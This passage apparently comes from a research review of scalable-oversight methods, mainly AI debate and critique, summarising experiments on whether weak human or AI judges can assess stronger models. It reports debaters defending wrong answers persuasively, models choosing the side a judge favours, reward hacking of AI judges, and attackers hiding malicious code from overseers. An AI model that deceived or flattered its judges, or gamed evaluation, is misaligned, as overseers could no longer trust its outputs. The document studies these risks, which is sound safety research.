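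When reviewers worked with CriticGPT, they found more problems than they did alone but no more than CriticGPT found by itself. They also removed some of its false alarms, including bugs that didn't exist. When compared at the same number of false alarms, the teams found more problems than CriticGPT alone. So people who were worse than CriticGPT at finding bugs could still improve its work, because they could recognize some of its false claims. They might lose that ability if those claims became as convincing as the arguments in Wen and colleagues' study.

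McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a human had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person who reviewed the answer with its critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Second reviewers without critiques did so for only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison somewhat overstates CriticGPT's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. It still suggests that the first reviewers had missed many real mistakes.

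The critics in both studies had nothing to gain by misleading the evaluator. McAleese and colleagues also did not check whether training on the assisted reviews produces a better model, because that would have been too expensive. They warn that critics may remove some human biases and introduce new ones, which a model could then learn to exploit during training.

### Replacing the non-experts with a model

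All four experiments used models that are now at least two years old. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cite sandwiching as background, but use a weaker AI model in place of the human supervisor. A model can deliver the huge number of verdicts that training requires, but it may be fooled by different tricks than people are, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how well human non-experts would cope with a current assistant.

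Repeating the 2022 experiment today would also require much harder questions. According to Elasky and colleagues, among benchmarks made up of single questions whose answers a program can check, only the hardest are still difficult for the best models. Sandwiching requires experts who do better than the model, and for many of the older tests there may no longer be any.

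## Does debate help people judge answers about a text they cannot read?

In the sandwiching experiments, nobody argued against the AI assistant. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers published four experiments in which people heard a case for each side before judging. All four used two-option questions from QuALITY, the reading test built on long stories. In the first two, the arguments didn't help. In the later two, judges were about ten percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Samuel Bowman co-wrote all four papers, so the change in results doesn't reflect a split between supporters and critics of debate.

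### Two experiments in which arguments added nothing

The first experiment was a minimal debate in which each side argued only once. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, had 14 freelance writers read stories and argue for answers that the researchers had chosen. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three excerpts from the story. When a judge picked their answer, writers earned a bonus of 10 cents for a right answer and 50 cents for a wrong one, which is harder to defend.

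The judges were 194 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They could look at the story but had only 90 seconds per question, too little time to read it all. Some had the story alone, some also saw both sides' excerpts, and some saw the excerpts and the arguments as well. On about half of the questions, both hurried and careful readers had found the wrong option tempting. Judges got 68.0% of these right with the story alone, 73.3% with the excerpts added, and 71.7% with the excerpts and arguments added. The order was the same on the other questions.

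The paper's title therefore slightly overstates its result. Excerpts and arguments together raised accuracy by one to five points compared with the story alone, depending on the type of question. But the experiment did not find any benefit from the arguments once judges had the excerpts, which the debaters had picked.

In a survey afterwards, 21 of 91 workers said they had ignored the arguments from the start or given up on them as misleading. These workers were no less accurate than the others. Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments were unhelpful because the two sides wrote independently, so neither pointed out the flaws in the other's case.

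Six months later, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They hired ten writers to rebut the existing arguments. The researchers also chose better judges, the top 16 of 32 people from a pilot, and gave them up to five minutes for each verdict. Judges could still see the story, and they gave one verdict after the opening arguments and another after the rebuttals. The comparison group saw the same excerpts without any arguments.

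Without arguments, judges were right 74.8% of the time at both stages. With arguments, they were right 72.8% of the time after the openings and 72.2% after the rebuttals. Parrish and colleagues then changed the bonuses so that abstaining paid better unless a judge was at least 75% sure. Judges then answered wrongly about 13% or 14% of the time, with or without arguments. No difference between judges with and without arguments was statistically significant, although a study with 16 judges could easily miss a small effect in either direction.

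Bad writing is unlikely to explain the result. The researchers rated the arguments and rebuttals for four of the stories, and the average was above 7 out of 10 for both right and wrong answers. At least 85% of the rebuttals clearly responded to the opposing argument. The raters also noticed that anyone defending a plainly false answer was at a strong disadvantage, while the two sides were about equally convincing on questions that called for interpretation, such as one about a story's mood.

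### Taking the story away from the judge

Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge, who had to depend on the debaters. Their 19 participants, who took turns as debaters and judges, included 12 undergraduates from the New York University debate team and six of the researchers. The debaters wrote opening statements at the same time and then replied in turn. Each turn could have up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations. The judge could ask questions and chose when to end the debate.

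After each round, the judge stated a probability for each answer. The final score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the probability the judge assigned to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who is certain and right without asking for another round scores 0, and one who stops just as early at 50-50 scores −1. Judges do best under this rule by reporting what they believe and stopping when another round would probably teach them little.

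Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. If debate had no advantage, a gap this large would appear by chance about 4% of the time (p = 0.04), or just under 5% after adjusting for who was judging. A rough calculation from the sample sizes puts the true advantage between about zero and 20 percentage points. The comparison was also not fully controlled, because data collection began in February 2023 but the team only developed consultancy in June, by which time some of the participants had changed.

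Debate's advantage came from the cases where consultants defended wrong answers, because they fooled the judge 40% of the time. Debate protects the judge against such consultants, so how much it helps depends on how often the consultant is wrong. A judge who always believed a consultant who was wrong 16% of the time would be right 84% of the time, the same as with debate. The ten-point gain is therefore specific to a consultant who is wrong half the time.

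With GPT-4 as the debater, debate had no such lead. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy, compared with 84% and 74% when people argued. Michael and colleagues read these results as a trend in which debate gets better and consultancy gets worse as debaters become more skilled. The trend is plausible but weakly supported, because the study found no significant difference between the GPT-4 sessions and either human condition, and students differ from GPT-4 in many ways besides skill at arguing.

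### A positive result with AI debaters

Khan and colleagues used AI debaters throughout, mainly GPT-4-Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. Debates lasted three rounds and had the same 900-word limit as consultancies, so neither format had an advantage from giving the judge more to read. From 30 human judges, the team kept 21, selecting them for agreement with one another and for the quality of their explanations, without using the right answers. In the main test, these judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions.

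| Judge | Question and two answers only ("naive") | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

A naive judge sees the question and the two possible answers, but no story, quotations or arguments. This baseline measures how often a judge can pick the right answer from the wording alone. For a language model, it also tests whether the model remembers the story from its training data. The model scored 48%, about what guessing would produce, so memory probably wasn't helping it. A model that could read the whole story scored 92.5%.

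The rise in human judges' accuracy from 60% to 88% is inexact because the two figures come from different questions. Khan and colleagues measured the naive baseline after the main test, on a separate set of 24 questions. The difference in questions is unlikely to account for a 28-point gap, but doing better than guesswork is an easy test for debate.

Debate's lead over consultancy is more informative. It was significant both when people read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and when they could question the models between rounds (p = 0.048). The 953 verdicts cover only 47 questions, so they are weaker evidence than 953 independent verdicts would be. But the lead is unlikely to be a fluke, because the team had also run several smaller experiments with different prompts, models and questions, and debate beat consultancy in every one that compared the two.

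The result fits Michael and colleagues' suggestion that GPT-4 had tied because it argued badly. But Khan and colleagues also found a gap in their first small experiment, which used no special method for improving the model's arguments. That experiment used GPT-4-32k, the same model that had produced the tie, so the model's ability was probably not the main obstacle. Better prompts are a likelier explanation, although the judges, questions and format had also changed.

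### Did more persuasive debaters make judges more accurate?

Khan and colleagues also tested whether judges become more accurate as debaters become more persuasive.

A method called best-of-16 made debaters more persuasive without further training. The debater wrote 16 versions of its argument, and another model, which could not see the story, estimated how likely each was to persuade the judge. The highest-scoring version went into the debate. The procedure never used the right answer. In some cases, a model also criticised a draft and the debater revised it.

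The team entered 20 such debaters in a tournament with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and gave them Elo ratings. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win a share 1/(1 + 10^((E₂−E₁)/400)) of their debates, so a debater with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time. The truth advantage is a debater's rating when defending right answers minus its rating when defending wrong ones.

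Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the right answer, and this advantage grew with their overall rating. The team then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 new questions, and the judge was more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. With consultants, however, the judge was less accurate when they were more persuasive. Proponents of debate had hoped for the debate result, because it suggests that rewarding persuasion could also lead to true answers.

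However, persuasiveness in this tournament was closely tied to general ability. A debater's underlying model was the best predictor of its rating, and stronger debaters used more and longer genuine quotations. They may have made judges more accurate mostly by finding better evidence rather than through rhetoric.

The evidence from human judges is also more limited. People were less accurate when the debaters were based on Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5 than when they were based on GPT-4-Turbo. But they were about equally accurate with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, although AI judges' ratings put Claude 139 points above GPT-3.5 and only 62 points below GPT-4-Turbo. Those ratings are evidently a poor guide to what persuades people. When people read finished debates between GPT-4 models, their accuracy was between 86% and 92% in every experiment, whether the debater had chosen from 16 drafts or used its first.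 The questions varied, so these results could hide a small benefit from choosing among drafts, but a large one should have been visible.

Some of the measured truth advantage may exist because companies train chat models to be honest. Khan and colleagues found that their debaters often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. The team reduced the problem by changing the prompts and using the most tempting wrong answers, but still warns that debate may not suit deceptive models. Choosing among 16 drafts also optimizes a debater much less than reinforcement learning does, so the result doesn't show what happens when models are trained to win.

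### What could explain the change from no effect to a gain?

The experiments differ in so many ways that no single comparison between them shows why the results changed.

| | Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | One argument per side | Argument and rebuttal per side | Judge decides; 2.7 rounds on average between people | Three rounds |
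| Who debates | Freelance writers | Freelance writers | Student debaters and researchers, or GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo and other models |
| Can the judge see the story? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genuine quotations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Time limit | 90 seconds | Five minutes per verdict | None, but extra rounds cost points | Four weeks for the 47 questions |
| Can the judge ask questions? | No | No | Yes | In some debates |
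| Main baseline | Story alone, or story and quotations | Story and quotations | Consultancy | Consultancy, or question and answers only |
| Effect on human accuracy | No gain from arguments | No gain from arguments | 10 points with human debaters, none with GPT-4 | 10 points |

Judges had genuine quotations in all four experiments, so quotations can't explain the change. The chance to ask questions doesn't seem to matter much either. Khan and colleagues compared debates with and without questions from the human judge and found identical accuracy.

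Michael and colleagues think length may have mattered, because a liar in an open-ended debate always has to worry that the opponent will get another turn. But experiments that changed little besides length have not found that longer debates help. Adding rebuttals made no difference in the second 2022 experiment. Khan and colleagues tried up to six rounds with AI judges and got the best accuracy after one or two. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges were equally accurate after one turn and after two. None of these tests used an open-ended debate with a human judge who couldn't see the story, so length could still matter there.

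That leaves two strong candidate explanations, the hidden story and the baseline. Both changed between 2022 and 2023, and none of the four studies varied either alone with human judges. Michael and colleagues suggest that the earlier judges, who could see the story, may have learned more from skimming it than from the debaters, and so gave the debaters little attention.

The two pairs of experiments used different baselines, so their results may not conflict. Parrish and colleagues compared quotations plus arguments with quotations alone, which tests whether the arguments add anything to the evidence. The later experiments compared two opposed debaters with a single adviser, which tests whether having an opponent helps. Quotations from two sides could be better than quotations from one, even if the arguments around them add nothing.

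### Is debate only a way of finding the right passage?

The most serious objection to the positive results is that they may come from retrieving hidden text. Suppose a debater finds the sentence that settles the question, software confirms that it appears in the text, and the judge reads it. The judge becomes more accurate, but a good search engine could have done the same job. That gain would be little evidence that debate helps people weigh arguments they could not otherwise assess.

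Khan and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this objection. They gave an AI judge debates that contained only quotations, only arguments, or both. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding arguments to quotations reduced its accuracy because the arguments helped the side defending the wrong answer. Human judges also seem to rely on quotations. In a survey completed by 16 of the 21 judges, 81% said they mostly used quotations to decide. In 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the honest side had chosen its quotations badly.

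In the experiment with human debaters, however, judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancy, although debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average and consultants revealed 5.8%. Debate's advantage therefore didn't come simply from showing judges more of the story. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim becomes more credible when a well-informed opponent has had the chance to refute it and hasn't. If so, judges were drawing a sensible inference from the exchange between debaters as well as reading the evidence.

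Another possible explanation for the same figures is that debate still works by retrieving evidence, but retrieves it better than consultancy because two rivals are searching. A consultant who defends a wrong answer can quote at length and leave out the one passage that matters, while an opponent has a strong incentive to supply it. Judges failed to get key evidence out of the consultant in 52% of the mistaken consultancies that Michael and colleagues examined, and in 74% of those that Khan and colleagues examined.

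An experiment could separate these explanations by showing only the quotations from finished debates to people who can't see the story. If those people were about as accurate as judges who read the full debates, the arguments would be adding nothing. Parrish and colleagues made this comparison with people who could see the story, and Khan and colleagues made it with an AI judge. In both cases, accuracy was about the same with the quotations alone. None of the four studies made the comparison with people who couldn't see the story, which is the case that matters most for the objection.

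Even if the objection is right, it is useful to find the evidence an adviser left out. A person who asks an AI system about a thousand-page contract would benefit from a second system that looks for clauses the first one didn't mention. But this benefit depends on something like a certified quotation. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without one, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is true, and the judge could not find out.

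The researchers reply that hidden text stands in for expertise. A real expert knows far more than they could explain in one conversation, so anyone who consults them has to decide from a small part of what they know. Michael and colleagues argue that hiding the story is closer to this situation than giving the judge 90 seconds with it. They also point out that judges could not have worked out the answer by reading large parts of the story, because they saw too little of it. Khan and colleagues add a practical reason for hiding the text, which is that a judge who knows as much as the debaters can ignore the debate.

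This reply is convincing for knowledge that somebody has written down but much less so for skill, since a student can read a line of a proof without understanding why it follows. Michael and colleagues concede that they tested only a limited kind of expertise and that their results might not extend to gaps in reasoning ability. They also doubt that a short debate could convey an expert's intuition, which may come from thousands of examples. Khan and colleagues briefly tried GPT-4 debaters with a weaker AI judge and no hidden text, and saw no improvement.

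### What this means for the first crux

People who can't see the text judge answers more accurately with debate than by guessing or relying on one adviser who is wrong half the time. Khan and colleagues' experiment could have counted against debate, because their debaters were competent and debate might have done no better than the single adviser. Two teams, one using human debaters and the other AI debaters, have found that debate beats the single adviser by about ten percentage points. Neither team has shown that debate would beat a mostly honest adviser, or that people do better with the full debate than with only the quotations from both sides.

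Judges also made many confident mistakes after debates. In Michael and colleagues' human debates, judges who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time. Khan and colleagues' judges were more cautious. 65% of their verdicts came from finished debates in which the judge was at least 75% confident, and 94% of those were right. That accuracy would be good enough for many purposes, but it falls well short of Bowman's standard.

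All of this evidence comes from one dataset, and the two later studies kept only questions that every unhurried reader had answered correctly. This is a sensible way to ensure that each question has a right answer, but it probably also removes many of the interpretive questions on which Parrish and colleagues found the two sides equally convincing. The side defending the correct answer may therefore have a larger advantage on the remaining questions than it would across the whole dataset.

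The stories also give judges no reason to prefer either answer. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. People are rarely so undecided about questions of medicine or economic policy, and a false answer that fits what they already believe may be much easier to defend. More experiments on QuALITY could measure the ten-point gain more precisely. But to test whether the gain persists when judges are prejudiced, researchers would need questions on which people already have strong and sometimes mistaken opinions.

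## Does debate still help when nothing is hidden from the judge?

Hidden-text experiments can't show whether debate helps a judge who has all the evidence but is less skilled at using it. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the first broad test of that case. AI models played every part, with weaker models standing in for human judges.

### Nine tasks and four judges

The team made two-option questions from nine datasets and used 128 from each. Three datasets worked like the QuALITY experiments, with an article that only the debaters could read. In the other six, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. They covered mathematics, formal logic, graduate-level science, college subjects, common misconceptions and questions about images. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides. The judges were Gemma 7B (a small open model), GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

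Debate beat consultancy on all the tasks, but it did much less well compared with having the judge answer alone. On the five text tasks without a hidden article, Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself, were less accurate after debates than when they answered alone. GPT-3.5 was more accurate with debate (p = 0.037), and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference (p = 0.1).

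Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative judges, because Gemma 7B may have been too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. That is reasonable, but it leaves a single, barely significant gain. Even if debate had no effect, a p-value that low would appear for at least one of four judges about one time in seven.

On tasks with an article, every judge scored highest when given the article, and even Gemma 7B did better with the text than with a debate about it between two stronger models. The team writes that strong evidence for debate would have been judges scoring clearly higher with debate than when answering alone, and ideally as high as with the article, but it found neither result.

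The researchers suspect that debate produced no gain because of the judges. Companies tune these models to answer questions directly, so judging a debate may be an unfamiliar task. Other researchers can test whether some training in it produces a gain. Telling the judges to reason step by step before their verdict did not help, and it often made them less accurate.

### An adviser who has to lie

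Debate may outperform consultancy largely because consultants must defend the wrong answer half the time. Open consultancy removes that handicap by letting the consultant choose its answer.

Kenton and colleagues, who credit the idea to Fabien Roger, applied it to sessions they had already run. They kept only the consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly. In the debates, they treated the debater assigned the model's own answer as the one who had chosen its side.

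With this change, debate's overall lead disappeared. Judges were about equally accurate with open debate and open consultancy when they could see everything, and more accurate with open consultancy when an article was hidden from them.

The two formats still produced different mistakes. Judges believed the open consultant about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debates, they accepted right answers somewhat less often but rejected far more of the wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. A judge who accepts 90% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones is correct 820 times but accepts 90 wrong answers. A judge who accepts 85% of the right answers and 45% of the wrong ones is also correct 820 times but accepts only 45 wrong answers.

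The second judge is better for training, because approving a wrong answer rewards a mistake, which is worse than withholding a reward from a right answer. Someone who just wants an answer has less reason to prefer debate.

Letting a model choose which answer to defend also doesn't guarantee that it will choose the one it would otherwise give. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four models to pick a side on moral and opinion questions after reading a description of the judge. The models tended to pick the side the judge would favour, even when they had consistently given the opposite answer beforehand. But they were more persuasive to an AI judge when they argued for their original position.

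The researchers take this as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. It also suggests a problem with experiments that assign the answers. A debater assigned a wrong answer usually "knows" that it is wrong, which may make its arguments less convincing. A model that had reached the same wrong answer itself might be harder to beat, so debaters defending the right answer may have an advantage in these experiments partly because they believe what they are arguing.

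### A critic who is free to agree

In 2026, Elasky and colleagues removed forced advocacy. A model called the proposer solves a problem and argues for its solution. A second copy of the same model, the critic, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model then labels the solution right or wrong. In the comparison condition, the proposer argues for its solution without a critic.

The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning in which the solver must produce a grid that exactly matches a hidden target. A program can check the solutions to both kinds of problem, and the judge sees the whole problem and the proposed solution.

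The study scores judges by macro-F1, because a judge who approves everything can be quite accurate when most solutions are right. For the verdict "wrong", precision (P) is the share of solutions labelled wrong that are wrong, and recall (R) is the share of wrong solutions that the judge labels wrong. The F1 score is 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either P or R is low. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "wrong" and "right".

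For example, suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right. A judge who approves all of them is 70% accurate, but its F1 score is 0.82 for "right" and 0 for "wrong", so its macro-F1 is only 0.41. A judge who approves 60 of the right solutions and rejects 20 of the wrong ones is 80% accurate and has a macro-F1 of 0.76. The second judge is 10 points more accurate, but its macro-F1 is 35 points higher, so the gains in the table can't be read as extra correct verdicts per hundred.

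| Debater and judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Change in macro-F1 from debate | How often the judge did its own checking, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% and 65% | +14.0 points (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63% and 13% | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61% and 29% | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
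| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% and 59% | +1.4 points, not significant | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% and 52% | −0.2 points, not significant | 67% → 53% |

Where debate helped, it was mostly because judges approved fewer wrong solutions. The share of wrong solutions they approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected right solutions about as often as before. Extra computation doesn't seem to explain the gain, because adding a second independent consultant on the code tasks didn't close the gap with debate.

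The size of the gain is less certain. With a simpler prompt, the first pair's judge did better under consultancy, which halved debate's lead. Elasky and colleagues did not repeat the logic tests with that prompt, so the two largest gains could shrink too.

### When does the critic help?

A bigger gap in problem-solving ability between debater and judge does not explain why debate helped some pairs and not others. Debate did not help with Qwen3.5-35B, whose solve rate was 13 percentage points higher than its judge's, but it did help with Qwen3.5-122B, whose lead was less than nine points.

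According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helps only when the critic classifies solutions better than the judge does alone and the judge checks the criticism instead of just summarising it. In both pairs where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions. The judges also became less careful once a critic had spoken. Among the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed, gpt-oss-20B had worked through the problem itself in 82% of cases with a consultant but only 31% with a debate.

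The explanation is plausible, but the researchers acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish it. Two pairs met neither condition and the other three met both, so the data can't show which condition mattered. The three pairs that benefited were also the most capable, so some other advantage of stronger models could be responsible.

The judges in the successful pairs also ended up within three points of the critic's own macro-F1, so a developer could have got labels of about the same quality by using the critic's opinion alone. The judge is only worth having if the critic might mislead it, and nobody had trained or told this critic to do so. The experiment is good evidence that a weak judge can use expert criticism, but it provides little evidence of how the judge would cope with a critic skilled at deception.

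The result also did not depend on a back-and-forth argument. When the researchers removed the rebuttals, between 94% and 99% of the verdicts in the successful pairs stayed the same. Kenton and colleagues had also found no significant difference between one turn and three. This is a problem for the case for debate, because in the complexity theorem debate's extra power comes from many exchanges. An answer followed by one objection is much closer to the critique experiments with CriticGPT. Rebuttals might still be useful in training, which neither study tested.

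Code and logic puzzles are stand-ins for harder cases. According to *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the long-term aim is to evaluate work such as research proposals and experimental plans, which no program can grade. A research note reports a null result so far for using debate to check research, but it is preliminary.

### People who already have an opinion

Human judges bring their own beliefs to a debate, and experiments with the QuALITY stories could not test the effect of those beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about Covid-19 and 34 sceptics to judge claims that experts had checked against journal articles, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant and could cite reference sources, so the judges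 did not start with all the information it had.

Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies. Debate's lead over consultancy was 15 points among people with mainstream views and 5 among sceptics. The paper's text gives p = 0.2 for the sceptics, which is not significant, but a figure caption gives p < 0.01.

The consultant again had to defend the wrong answer about half the time. In the published breakdown, judges were right in about 84% of the sessions where the consultant was right and about 37% of those where it was wrong. If those rates stayed the same, judges would be more accurate with a consultant who was right more than about 70% of the time than they were with debate. The rates might change, though, since people may trust a reliable adviser more.

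The sceptics' views also didn't mislead them much about these claims. They were right 62% of the time before the debates, compared with 64% for the mainstream group. Judges with strong opinions were a harder test, and debate corrected 33% of those who were confident and wrong, while consultancy corrected 42%. That difference could easily be chance. Debate's advantage with confident judges came from stopping those who were already right from being misled.

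Carro and colleagues (2026) gave the debaters no sources and chose scientific and technological topics that people know little about. For each topic, a participant first picked one of two general statements, for example that someone has, or has not, built an aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two more specific claims, read a debate about them and chose again. In one example, a debater argued that the United States had restricted an existing market for supersonic travel, and pointed to Concorde. The opponent had to argue that no such market could have existed because nobody had made the technology work.

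The study divided 507 human judges among several formats. The main debate result comes from 92 of them, who each read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Before reading it, 38 (41.3%) were right, and afterwards 53 (57.6%) were. Nineteen people switched to the right answer and four switched away from it (p = 0.028). Among 80 people who had a consultancy instead, the number of correct answers fell from 41 to 39.

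### How good is 57.6%?

With 92 judges, a score of 57.6% has a margin of error of about ten points, so after the debate the judges may have done no better than the 50% expected from guessing. Khan and colleagues' human judges reached 88% on stories they couldn't see, with software verifying the quotations. The questions differed too much for a direct comparison, but the gap in scores suggests that judging may be much harder when nobody can check what either side asserts.

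The improvement is more convincing than the final score, but it partly reflects how the researchers chose the sample. They balanced it so that about half the participants held the correct general belief and half the false one, removing some responses at random if the groups were uneven. A false general belief makes the matching false claim look more plausible. Participants with the correct general belief were right 61.7% of the time before the debate and 70.2% afterwards. Among those with the false belief, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%.

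This balance is useful because it lets debate change minds in either direction. It also means 41.3% isn't an estimate of what the public knows. If nine people in ten had held the correct general belief, the same rates would have given about 58% before the debate and 68% after it, a gain of 10 points instead of 16.

Debate's advantage over consultancy is also uncertain. The debate group happened to start ten points lower than the consultancy group and finished nine points higher, but with groups this small, the margin of error on the final difference is about 15 points. Debate's advantage is clearer when comparing how much each group changed, though the debate group's lower start left it more room to improve.

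Debate inflated judges' confidence less than consultancy did. After consultancies, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 while accuracy fell slightly. After debates, confidence rose from 58 to 68. Among everyone who judged a debate on the claims they had first considered, including people who later joined group discussions, only 28% of verdicts were given with at least 85 points of confidence, and 75% of those were right.

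Combining several judges' votes may help. When Carro and colleagues sorted participants into groups of three after the experiment and weighted their votes by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% after them. Letting people discuss a debate with one another made them more confident but no more accurate.

### Debate can talk a model out of the right answer

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to AI judges, which already answered most questions correctly without them. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% (p = 0.044). Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, which was not quite significant (p = 0.068), and it fell by a similar amount after consultancies. Three other commercial models showed no significant change. The largest effect was on Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, whose accuracy fell from 72% to 48%, about what guessing would give.

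That loss resembles Gemma 7B's in the DeepMind experiment, and both fit Irving and Askell's suggestion that debate makes weak judges worse. This is a risk for a developer who wants a cheap model to deliver thousands of verdicts, because a model that judges reasonably well alone may do worse when it reads a debate.

The researchers then instructed AI judges to hold either true or false general beliefs. Debate made Claude Sonnet 4 stick more closely to its assigned belief. Its accuracy fell from 13% to 8% with a false belief and rose from 91% to 93% with a true one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with a false belief rose from 4% to 20%. These results may reflect how models follow instructions more than prejudice, because the prompt told the judge to stay in character but also to change its mind if the arguments were good enough.

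### Do stronger debaters help more?

Kenton and colleagues also ran a tournament among debaters ranging from Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro. All were more persuasive when defending correct answers, especially on the text tasks without a hidden article. This is some of the broadest evidence for the truth advantage, although their developers had trained all these models to be honest.

The advantage did not clearly grow with the debaters' strength, though it had in Khan and colleagues' experiment on QuALITY. Stronger debaters made judges more accurate when an article was hidden from them but made little difference when nothing was hidden, probably because judges who can see everything rely less on the debaters. Letting Gemini 1.5 Pro pick the most persuasive of four drafts raised its rating but did not make judges significantly more accurate. The team calls this a mildly negative sign, because selecting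 for persuasiveness is a rough substitute for training a model to win.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to predict what happens as the gap in ability between an overseer and the model it oversees widens. They compared models in four games, including debate, and related each model's success to its general ability, measured by its Chatbot Arena rating. In debates on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges, but more capable debaters were no better at defeating the judge. In a game about hiding malicious behaviour in code, attackers gained more from extra ability than overseers did.

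The team then used these trends to model a chain of oversight. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to work, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances for each step, p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. Shorter steps are each more likely to succeed, but the chain needs more of them. Four steps with an 85% chance of success each give the whole chain a 52% chance.

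At a gap of 400 rating points, where the stronger model should win about 91% of direct contests, debate had an estimated success rate of 51.7%. The rates for the other three games were between 9% and 14%. All four rates were lower when the overseen system was stronger.

These figures are extrapolations from fitted lines, and nobody has observed such a chain succeed or fail. The trends also don't isolate the benefit of debate, because a more capable judge would answer more of the TruthfulQA questions correctly even without hearing any arguments. Even if the figures are accurate, a method that fails about half the time at this gap would be inadequate for controlling a dangerous system. Engels and colleagues also assume that the two debaters oppose each other rather than cooperate to deceive the judge.

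### What remains of the two cruxes

With nothing hidden from the judge, debate helped in three of the five pairs that Elasky and colleagues tested and gave no gain in the other two. Debate can therefore help without revealing hidden text, but these results support that only for cases that meet the paper's two conditions. A developer would have to show that both conditions hold before relying on debate, which is hardest for questions whose answers nobody knows.

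The evidence on stronger debaters is thinner. None of these experiments found that judges became less accurate as both debaters improved, which would have been the clearest warning. But the rise in accuracy on QuALITY, which had encouraged proponents, nearly disappeared on tasks where the judge had all the information. The tournament's main judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, was at least as capable as every debater, so even a clear rise would not have shown that a judge can accurately assess debaters much more capable than itself.

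## Does debate hold up when models are trained to win it?

In most experiments so far, the debaters were not trained to win. But debate is a training method, so the judge's verdicts have to stay accurate as reinforcement learning makes the debaters better at winning.

A judge who accepts 90% of right solutions and 30% of wrong ones will accept 72% of the solutions from a model that gets 70% of its problems right. The model can raise this to 78% by getting 80% of the problems right or, without solving any more problems, by making its wrong solutions convincing enough that the judge accepts half of them. The reward is the same either way, so training will favour whichever change is easier to learn.

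Learning to convince a judge may well be easier than learning to solve the problem. When Kenton and colleagues trained models on mathematics in 2026, gains in reward carried over to new problems more fully when the reward came from an AI judge than when it came from an answer key. They suggest that a judge may have the same weaknesses on every problem, while a mathematical skill helps with only some.

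Debate adds an opponent that gains by exposing wrong solutions, but also by persuading the judge that a right solution is wrong. This creates a second way to exploit the judge.

### First attempts with hidden stories

In the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan's team trained versions of Claude 2 to argue about QuALITY stories that the judge couldn't read. The model wrote one argument for each of two answers, without seeing the opposing argument. Its reward for each argument depended on how strongly the judge preferred the answer it supported to the other. The team trained the judge at the same time, on 1,586 questions with known answers. On 500 new questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%.

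This rise doesn't show that better debaters helped, because the judge was learning too. Accuracy did not clearly increase with the debaters' strength, and it was much lower when one debater was stronger than the other.

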